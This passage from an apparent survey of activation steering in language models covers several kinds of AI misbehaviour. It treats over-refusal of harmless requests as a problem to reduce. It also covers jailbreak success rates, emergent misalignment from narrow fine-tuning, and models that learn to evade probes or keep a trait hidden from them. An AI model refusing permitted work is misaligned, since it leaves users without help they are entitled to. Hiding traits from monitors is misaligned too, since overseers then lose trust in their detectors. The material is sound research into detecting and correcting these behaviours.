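Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

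The researchers then steered Gemma with each direction on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group right. With every direction, the steered model refused at least 92 per cent of each group, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Such strong steering leaves little room for directions to differ, but the researchers report much the same trade-off at lower strengths. The style of refusal did vary between directions. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it was not human, while the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

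Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two would be similar versions of these that the model could properly answer. Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable versions gave one direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. This is higher than most of Joad and colleagues' figures, perhaps partly because matching the prompts removed differences in topic.

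Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lay along the line midway between the two. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it adds no new evidence. With a similarity of 0.75, the figure must be √((1 + 0.75)/2) ≈ 0.94, and even two directions at right angles would give 0.71.

A probe trained on safety refusals recognised refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal generally made models refuse ordinary requests more often, though the effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. A developer who steers a model to decline dangerous requests should therefore check whether it also starts to claim ignorance.

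### Reducing needless refusals

Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to stop refusals like this while keeping justified ones. They subtracted the model's mean activations on plainly harmless prompts from its mean activations on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Removing the resulting direction from the 7-billion-parameter model's activations ended its refusals of the harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from about 2 to 46 per cent. The direction evidently included much of what produced justified refusals too.

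The researchers therefore removed the overlap before using the direction. If w is the direction for needless refusals and v is the direction for justified ones at length 1, the correction is

w ← w − λ(w · v)v.

With λ = 1, this is the same subtraction that removes a known topic from a steering vector. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered before and after steering with the corrected direction.

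| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |

These are real improvements, although three of the five models also answered slightly more of the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts came from the same benchmark as those used to find the direction. On two other sets of harmless prompts, Llama 2 7B improved from 13.6 to 42.4 per cent on one and from 59 to 65 per cent on the other.

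A value of λ below 1 leaves some of the overlap in place and makes the model less sensitive to ambiguous requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about cutting off a fish's head. A cautious model's answer includes a warning that this "can be harmful to the fish's health", while a less cautious model's answer only gives instructions.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of warnings, however. The researchers identified refusals of harmless prompts by looking for opening phrases such as "I cannot", so an answer with full instructions and three warnings counts as compliance. A developer who wants fewer warnings needs to count them separately, and probably also needs a separate contrast set containing each helpful answer both with and without warnings.

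In models that take audio input, *AOR-Bench* (2026) finds a similar trade-off, in which steering somewhat reduces needless refusals but may also reduce justified ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that rephrasing a prompt, or telling the model to ignore the word that triggers the refusal, also makes models answer more safe prompts. Both methods take less effort than steering, so it makes sense to try them first.

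### Steering only certain requests

A fixed refusal vector pushes every request towards refusal by the same amount. *PatchBench* (2026) includes this kind of steering as a control to show that it can produce high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens answers to harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with two directions, one to detect the type of request and another to change the answer.

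The direction that changes the answer was computed from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer. The direction used to recognise harmful requests was computed by pairing 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with ordinary instructions. Each direction is the first principal component of the centred activations.

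When a request arrives, the method compares the activation x with its projection onto the recognising direction c. If c has length 1, the score is

s = cos(x, (x · c)c) = |x · c| / ‖x‖,

which is the cosine similarity between x and c without its sign. (In practice, the researchers also apply a function that compresses large values in the projection.) A search over the training examples picks the layer, the threshold and whether the score should be above or below it. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the condition was a score below 0.048 at layer 7. If a request meets the condition, the method adds the refusal vector from then on:

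x ← x + fαv,

where f is 1 if the request meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

On new prompts, this raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. For Qwen 1.5, refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 0 to 2.2 per cent. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, which are much easier to tell apart from harmful requests than a question about killing the lights would be. Needless refusals may be more common in harder cases.

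The method can also combine or reverse conditions. A developer can make a model refuse any request that involves hate speech or legal advice, or make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies configurable refusal to models that accept images as well as text, and reports that they consistently refused few questions on the permitted subject.

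#### Later versions

Several later methods replace the on-off switch with more gradual control. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two are distinct. SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to intervene. *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes the steering vector from the activation itself, using a transformation designed to give almost zero for harmless prompts.

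Conditional steering can also depend on properties other than harm. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) detects whether an argument is logically valid and steers the model in opposite directions for valid and invalid arguments. This raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for reducing needless refusals. The paper's own method trains a small network to give low scores to activations from suitable answers and high scores to activations from needless refusals or harmful answers. While the model writes, the method moves each activation a little in the direction that lowers its score fastest. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

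| Method | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.3% | 10.7% | 31.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| Conditional steering | 70.3% | 10.9% | 30.6% |
| AdaSteer | 81.1% | 13.5% | 27.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.3% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 82.6% | 9.4% | 31.6% |

All five methods made the model answer many more harmless prompts, and most of them reduced safety only slightly. The new method did best on every measure, though researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 14.8 to 78.4 per cent, and the share of harmful prompts from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent.

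When a harm detector triggers steering to make a model refuse, the detector may matter more than the steering. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used a harm detector to trigger a refusal vector in several kinds of language model. In one, this reduced the success rate of a common jailbreak from 98 to 5 per cent. But returning a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired worked just as well, so a developer who only wants a refusal can skip the steering. Steering is more useful when a fixed message isn't enough, as in *ALTSTEER*, which steers the model to refuse the harmful part of a request and then offer a constructive alternative.

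### Hedging and false statements

A model's wording should reflect how uncertain its answers are. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) took separate measurements of how uncertain a model's answers sound and how much their meaning varies. They had a judge model score the wording for uncertainty. To measure the variation in meaning, they asked the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if every answer means the same thing and about 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings.

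The two kinds of uncertainty often didn't match. Many false answers were to questions where the model's answers varied widely in meaning but expressed little doubt.

The researchers found a direction for expressed uncertainty by taking the difference of means between questions that drew hesitant answers and questions that drew confident ones. Adding this direction made answers more hesitant in all three models they tested, and subtracting it made answers more confident. A direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

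They then used the direction to make the model's wording better match its actual uncertainty. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions. False answers include confident and hedged ones.

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Right answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |

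Most of the improvement came from the models declining to answer. Llama lost about one right answer for every three false ones it avoided, and Mistral about one for every six. That trade may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a trivia quiz. The researchers seem to have counted every false answer given before steering as confident, which may exaggerate the fall in confident false answers.

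Expressed uncertainty rose much more for Llama's wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for its right ones (0.17 to 0.20). This is the more encouraging result, because a model that hedged everything would not help users decide which answers to trust. One direction can steer hedging, but steering it well requires a second signal for when the model is likely to be wrong.

### Choosing between gambles

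Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that makes a model more or less willing to take risks. They offered Gemma-2-9B two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all.

This procedure measures how much the model likes each gamble. Suppose that π(z) is the strength of its preference for gamble z, and that it picks a new gamble z′ over z with probability

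π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

If the model's preference for the new gamble is three times as strong as for the other, it picks the new one 75 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, how often the model picks each gamble becomes proportional to its preference for that gamble. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from the model's activations, and used the regression's weights as a steering vector. They made a second vector in the same way from the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble. For comparison, they made a third by subtracting activations for words such as "safety" and "prudence" from activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble".

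The vectors were tested on four choices, including one between a certain $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and the same choice with losses instead of gains. Adding either of the two vectors based on the model's decisions made it more willing to gamble, and subtracting either made it less willing. The word-based vector had little effect, presumably because it represented the topic of risk rather than the willingness to take risks. A caution vector built from texts about danger could likewise represent the topic of danger rather than the tendency to be cautious.

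The vectors also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, from bungee jumping to cheating in an exam. Steering worked best at earlier layers for these ratings and at later layers for choices between gambles. This resembles the separation between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, though the only evidence for a separation here is the difference in layers.

The effects on longer text were less consistent. Steering towards risk with the vector from repeated choices made the model describe stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence. But when steered away from risk with the vector based on prices, the model called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing".

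The researchers chose the best layer using the same four gambles they report results on, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is. In their sample prompt, the gamble is also option A. Anyone repeating the test should swap the order of the options, because a vector applied in a model's late layers might simply make it more likely to write "A".

A developer could find out how closely the four kinds of caution are connected by steering one at a time and measuring all four in the same model. If a vector that makes the model take the $5 also makes it refuse to explain how to kill the lights, the developer will need to correct for the overlap or steer only where the extra caution is useful.

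## Changing a trait through training

Steering works only while someone applies it. A developer who uses the same direction during fine-tuning gets an ordinary model that needs no extra step when it runs. This saves little for a fixed vector, which the developer could build into the model as a constant, but it saves more for methods that take a reading at every token.

The better reason to use a direction in training is that steering can damage a model's abilities. Anthropic fine-tuned models on data that gave them unwanted traits, then steered against the persona vectors for those traits. This reversed the changes but could also lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the vectors during fine-tuning instead limited the same traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

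### Screening the data

A direction can help before training starts, by predicting what the data will teach. A training answer that shows a lot of a trait teaches little if the model would have shown just as much. Anthropic therefore compares each training answer with the model's own answer along the trait's direction:

projection difference = (reading of the training answer) − (reading of the model's own answer).

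If a training answer has a reading of 5.0 and the model's own answer has 2.0, the difference is 3.0, and the developer should look at that example. If the model's own answer already has 4.8, the difference is only 0.2.

Anthropic tested this on datasets it had built to produce evil, sycophancy and hallucination. One contained mistaken answers to mathematics questions, yet models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The projection difference predicted well which datasets would produce which traits.

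The researchers then used samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples with the highest differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the lowest usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait, so the readings identified examples that the language model had missed. For instance, some requests for romantic roleplay had high sycophancy readings, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

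*Anatomy of Post-Training* screens data with sparse autoencoder features instead, so the developer doesn't have to choose a trait first. The researchers took Dolci, an open dataset that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt, and found the groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how its answers changed. The changes predicted from the features matched the actual changes closely across the whole dataset (R² of 0.9) and less closely for particular kinds of prompt (0.58). Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they may be lower on other kinds of prompt.

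The screening also turned up preferred answers that complied with unsafe requests. After training on Dolci, the model did become easier to jailbreak.

### Preventative steering

A developer may want to keep flagged data because it can also contain something useful. Preventative steering adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on the data, and removes the vector after training. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The idea is that the vector already produces the trait during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

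Suppose a model's answers measure 2 along an evil direction, and fitting the training data requires 6. In the simplest account, when a steering vector is added during training, the weights learn only the part of the increase that the vector does not supply.

| Added during training | Change the weights learn | Reading once the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 6 |
| +4 | 0 | 2 |
| +6 | −2 | 0 |
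| −2 | +6 | 8 |

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, replicated the method with evil answers from Anthropic's persona vectors data. They added the evil vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at every token, throughout training. They then removed the vector, and a judge model scored the trained model for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 63.3 with a steering strength of 1, 33.3 with a strength of 2 and 2.8 with a strength of 9. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98 per cent of the evil score in place, so the protection depends on the vector's direction.

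Grant and colleagues also tested whether steering stops a model from learning what a developer wants to teach it, which MMLU doesn't measure because it tests what the model already knew. They rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned the harmless habit of writing in capitals. After ordinary training, 99.4 per cent of its text was in capitals. This fell to 50.8 per cent with a steering strength of 2, and strengths of 3 or more blocked the habit. Steering strongly enough to keep out the bad trait may therefore also stop the model from learning much of what the developer wanted.

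The method also worked unevenly across traits and models. At the strengths the researchers chose for comparison, Qwen2.5-7B trained on hallucinated answers scored 86.0 for hallucination with preventative steering and 99.3 without it. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 55.8 for evil with steering. In Qwen3-4B, a steering strength of 3 almost eliminated pirate speech (95.2 to 2.5) but barely reduced hallucination (99.2 to 98.5).

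#### Does the simple account hold?

Some of the results fit the account in the table. Under that account, strong enough steering should push a trait below its starting point, and it did. When Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model on more evil data, preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did. The model's error on the training data should also fall as strength increases, then rise once the vector supplies more of the trait than the data require, and the error was lowest at a strength of 0.75.

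But the account implies that the weights should learn hardly any evil at about this strength, and the model still scored 63.3 at a strength of 1. In another experiment, the researchers used no steering but deleted the part of the training signal along the evil direction at every layer. The model became almost as evil as before (89.6 compared with 90.0), so it can evidently learn the trait in ways that the direction does not capture.

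Before training, developers can run a check that takes little compute. They add the vector and compute whether the data would push activations further along the trait's direction or back against it. On Qwen3-4B, this check distinguished pirate speech, where preventative steering worked, from hallucination, where it failed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the check incorrectly predicted that steering would protect well against hallucination. The check can help developers choose between vectors, but they still need a trial run to find out whether a vector works.

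### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted directions from the activations throughout training, so that the model can't use them to fit the data. The developer subtracts the activations' component along each direction, as in steering, then runs the finished model without the subtraction.

The method's inventors tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the method reduced such misbehaviour roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

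*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports an even larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Removing these directions throughout training lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained.

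However, the model trained without these directions no longer learned the narrow behaviour in the data either. This matters little when that behaviour is giving reckless advice, but a developer needs to know whether the method would also stop a model from learning something useful. Nadaf's results can't settle this, because the score for the narrow behaviour came from the same alignment ratings that the intervention raised.

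Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector during training can strengthen the trait it is meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen models away from a misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Random vectors caused no such rise, and the result held across three training runs at each size. This matches the prediction in the last row of the table, since the weights learn extra evil to offset the subtraction. Full removal avoids the problem because it also takes out anything the weights add along the direction at that point.

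#### Comparing the methods

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of nine set-ups, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

They also tested inoculation prompting, which works like preventative steering but uses a prompt instead of a vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) puts "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. On average, both methods gave better trade-offs than concept ablation. Preventative steering also succeeded in two of three set-ups where a prompt could not draw out the unwanted trait, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it. This ranking is tentative because the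 margins of error were wide and the researchers used a single steering strength throughout.

Riché and colleagues' own method did even better on average. They train a small set of extra weights to show the unwanted trait, attach them to the model during the main training, and then discard them.

A model can also pass ordinary tests and still have the trait in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this for inoculation prompting, for mixing in harmless data and for further training afterwards. It did not test preventative steering, but Grant and colleagues found a related effect: most of the evil behaviour that remained after preventative steering disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. Developers should therefore test the model under the training prompt as well as new ones, because testing only under new prompts will make the protection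 look better than it is.

### Readings as a reward

A developer can also build a reading into the reward, the score that determines which answers training makes more likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* subtracts it:

r′ = r − λs.

The new reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward, s is the reading for an unwanted trait and λ sets how much the reading counts. If two answers have rewards of 5 and 4 and readings of 3 and 1, then with λ = 1 their new rewards are 2 and 3, and training favours the second answer. Adding λs instead of subtracting it encourages the trait.

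The researchers used this method during preference training on Dolci. It was among the best methods for undoing the heavy formatting that models learn from Dolci, such as bold text and emojis, although penalising one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. It was also the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without adding needless ones in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

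It did much less for sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before the preference training, and Dolci contained few clear examples to correct. Increasing λ returned sycophancy to roughly its level before that training, and increasing it further only reduced general ability. The researchers also tried to stop four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics. Even with the best method for each, they clearly reduced only one, the habit of adding invented links to answers on sensitive topics.

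In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to provide the main reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They trained the probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT's activations, using examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Some probes found factual claims and flagged those likely to be false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored the result. Using Gemini for the rewards would have cost about 90 times as much.

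The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but the trained model on its own accounted for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. The corrections themselves accounted for 13, and the other 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on most of ten standard tests barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

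*VSPO* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with steering. It uses steering vectors to vary the answers a model produces during training, to try to make the change in behaviour last after the vectors are removed.

### When training spoils the detector

A model trained to lower a probe's reading might stop showing the trait, or it might keep the trait and represent it in a way the probe misses. The second outcome would leave the developer worse off than before, because the model would still have the trait and the probe would no longer detect it.

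Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested for this in Gemma-3-1B. The model wrote five answers to each toxic comment, and a probe picked the least toxic as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one for preference training. The table compares this method with one that uses a classifier that reads only the text. Before training, 23 per cent of the answers were toxic.

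| What chose the answers | Toxic answers | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Detection still worked after training on the probe's choices, and it held up better than after training on the classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the distinction that the probe measures.

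They then added the probe's output to the training loss, so that training could adjust the activations specifically to lower that output. The AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, and toxicity hardly improved (35 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without the penalty). Probes retrained afterwards had an AUC of at least 0.957. All these results come from one small model and one run of each experiment, with toxicity measured on 100 prompts.

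Prasad and colleagues protected their probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the copy's. Probe design also matters. Wehner and Fritz cite reinforcement learning experiments in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that use attention or take the highest reading across tokens.

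Training can also make a steering vector less effective. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, steering the preferred answers towards refusal during training weakened the refusal vector's effect on the finished model, and recomputing the vector only partly restored that effect. Steering the rejected answers instead preserved more of the effect.

A developer who trains against a probe should keep at least one other probe out of training, retrain probes afterwards and check them all against new labels. Researchers could get these labels for toxicity and false claims by examining the text. Reliable labels are much harder to get for deception, where a probe would be most valuable because the text may show no sign of it.

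## Checking that steering worked and comparing it with prompting

A steering vector can raise the average score for a trait and still be of little use. The gain may come from only some inputs, or disappear on a new task or in another model. A sentence in the prompt may produce the same change with less damage. Developers can detect these problems before release, but only with broader tests than many steering papers report.

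### A test plan

| Part of the test | What to do | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Try zero and several positive and negative values | The vector disturbs the model without controlling the trait |
| Answers | Have the model write full answers instead of picking a letter | The vector only changes which letter the model picks |
| Tasks | Include the model's real work as well as questions like those in the contrast set | The effect depends on the kind of question |
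| Scores | Measure the trait, coherence, and accuracy on questions with known answers | The trait score rises while the text gets worse |
| Inputs | Record the change for each question as well as the average | Some answers move the wrong way |
| Rival | Write and revise a prompt as carefully as the vector | Steering was unnecessary |

Applying the vector with a negative strength is an easy check. If adding a verbosity vector makes answers longer, subtracting it should make them shorter. If both make answers longer, the vector is probably just disrupting the model and making it ramble.

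### What happens as the strength rises

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours were personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting styles such as double spacing. A judge model scored each answer for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. Behaviour scores typically rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

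The best strength also depended on the amount of data. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more kept giving better results as strength increased, presumably because they contained less noise to amplify.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Steering controlled the topic, sentiment and reading difficulty of the summaries, but strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced their quality.

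The damage came in two stages. First, the models made up facts that suited the steering. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment, for example, sometimes contained good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. The first stage is more dangerous because the text is still fluent, so a coherence score may not reveal the problem. A developer who steers a model that works from documents should therefore check its answers against those documents.

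Steering towards toxicity, by contrast, had no visible effect until the strength reached about 2, when the summaries were already breaking down into repeated toxic words. Safety training presumably kept weaker steering from working.

Larger models tolerated high strengths better. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping any token whose reading was already beyond that of the average positive example, which reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

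### When the average hides failures

Suppose a developer steers a model towards caution and scores its answers to ten questions from 0 to 100, with and without steering. Seven scores rise by 20 and three fall by 20. The average change is

(7 × 20 − 3 × 20) / 10 = +8.

A vector that raised all ten scores by 8 would produce the same average increase. But the first vector makes the model less cautious on three questions, and if those are about drug doses, the developer would be better off without it.

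A model that picks its words partly at random can give a different answer each time, so the developer needs several answers to each question, with and without steering, to distinguish a real reversal from chance.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study how the effect of steering varies from example to example. They found large variation, and some behaviours that they could not steer at any layer or strength. Simple biases accounted for part of the variation. A vector that partly favours the letter A, for instance, would help when the wanted answer is option A and hurt when it is option B. Simple changes to the data did not remove these biases.

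*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) also found that vectors made from each of seven kinds of prompt often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

#### Predicting which vectors will work

In the longer study of 36 behaviours described earlier, Braun looked for measurements that predict how reliably a vector will steer. One is how well the examples agree with each other. If dᵢ is the difference in activations for one pair in the contrast set and v is the steering vector, the agreement is the average of

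cos(dᵢ, v).

Suppose the differences alternate between (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, which is the steering vector, is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If they alternate between (3, 9) and (3, −9), the steering vector is the same, but the similarity is only 0.32 because each difference points mostly along the second axis. Behaviours whose differences were more similar to their average were easier to steer reliably.

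The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the vector. A common measure divides the gap between the groups' average readings by the standard deviation within the groups. In the earlier verbosity example the gap was 5, so the separation is 5 if the standard deviation is 1, and 1 if the standard deviation is 5.

Bas and Novak's result is compatible with this, despite seeming to contradict it, because they used the raw size of the gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the scatter. Across their 50 behaviours, that gap had almost no correlation with the trait score after steering (r = −0.045). Braun's measurements take little effort and could help a developer reject a poor contrast set early, but they come from multiple-choice questions in one model, Llama 2 7B, so they can't replace a test on written answers.

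### Which traits steer well, and on which tasks

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the steering vectors with Anthropic's persona vectors method, using everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each style, they searched two layers for the strength that gave the highest trait score while average coherence stayed at least 75 out of 100.

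| Among the ten best in both models | Among the ten worst in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
| Formal tone | Questions and answers |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |

The styles that worked were mostly ones that models already use and that can run through a whole answer. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that moderate steering mostly promotes text the model might have written anyway. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so steering every token equally suits it badly. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often didn't show the style at all.

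Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors and strengths on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in the summaries. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became considerably stronger. The researchers suggest that adding a personal style to a summary may be less natural for a model because summaries are usually impersonal.

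Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because one judge model scored the everyday questions from 0 to 100 and a different one scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A developer should still choose the strength again on the real task, because a strength chosen on everyday questions may be wrong for it.

Tan and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer. They found that vectors that worked in their original setting often worked reasonably well when the prompts changed, though that is a smaller change than going from short questions to summaries. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is awkward for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

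### Whether success carries over to other models

Most steering papers test only a few models, but *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of these methods steers a trait such as caution, so the results are only indirect evidence about trait vectors.

Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A model that sees five countries paired with their capitals can normally infer that it should give the capital of a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts like this, and a task vector is a copy of a whole activation. Inserting either into a prompt without examples should make the model do the task. The table shows how often this recovered a given share of the model's five-example accuracy across 11 tasks, such as antonyms,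 capitals and translation.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The best settings varied widely between models. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task, but in one Mistral model, the vector for the capitals task had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total. This is a reason to be careful with Izawa and colleagues' finding that three heads were enough to steer a persona in two models.

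The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more accurate by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. It raised the first Llama 7B model's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26 to 32 per cent, but it had no effect on most of the other nine models and lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44 to 39 per cent. The original study had tested DoLa only on the first Llama family.

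Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design choices, but found no general pattern that explained which models responded to steering. Trait vectors may be more robust, since *Beyond Multiple Choice* found broadly similar results in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Still, a developer who changes models should repeat the whole test.

### AxBench: steering against prompts and fine-tuning

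*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares many ways of controlling a model on the same tasks. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which express it.

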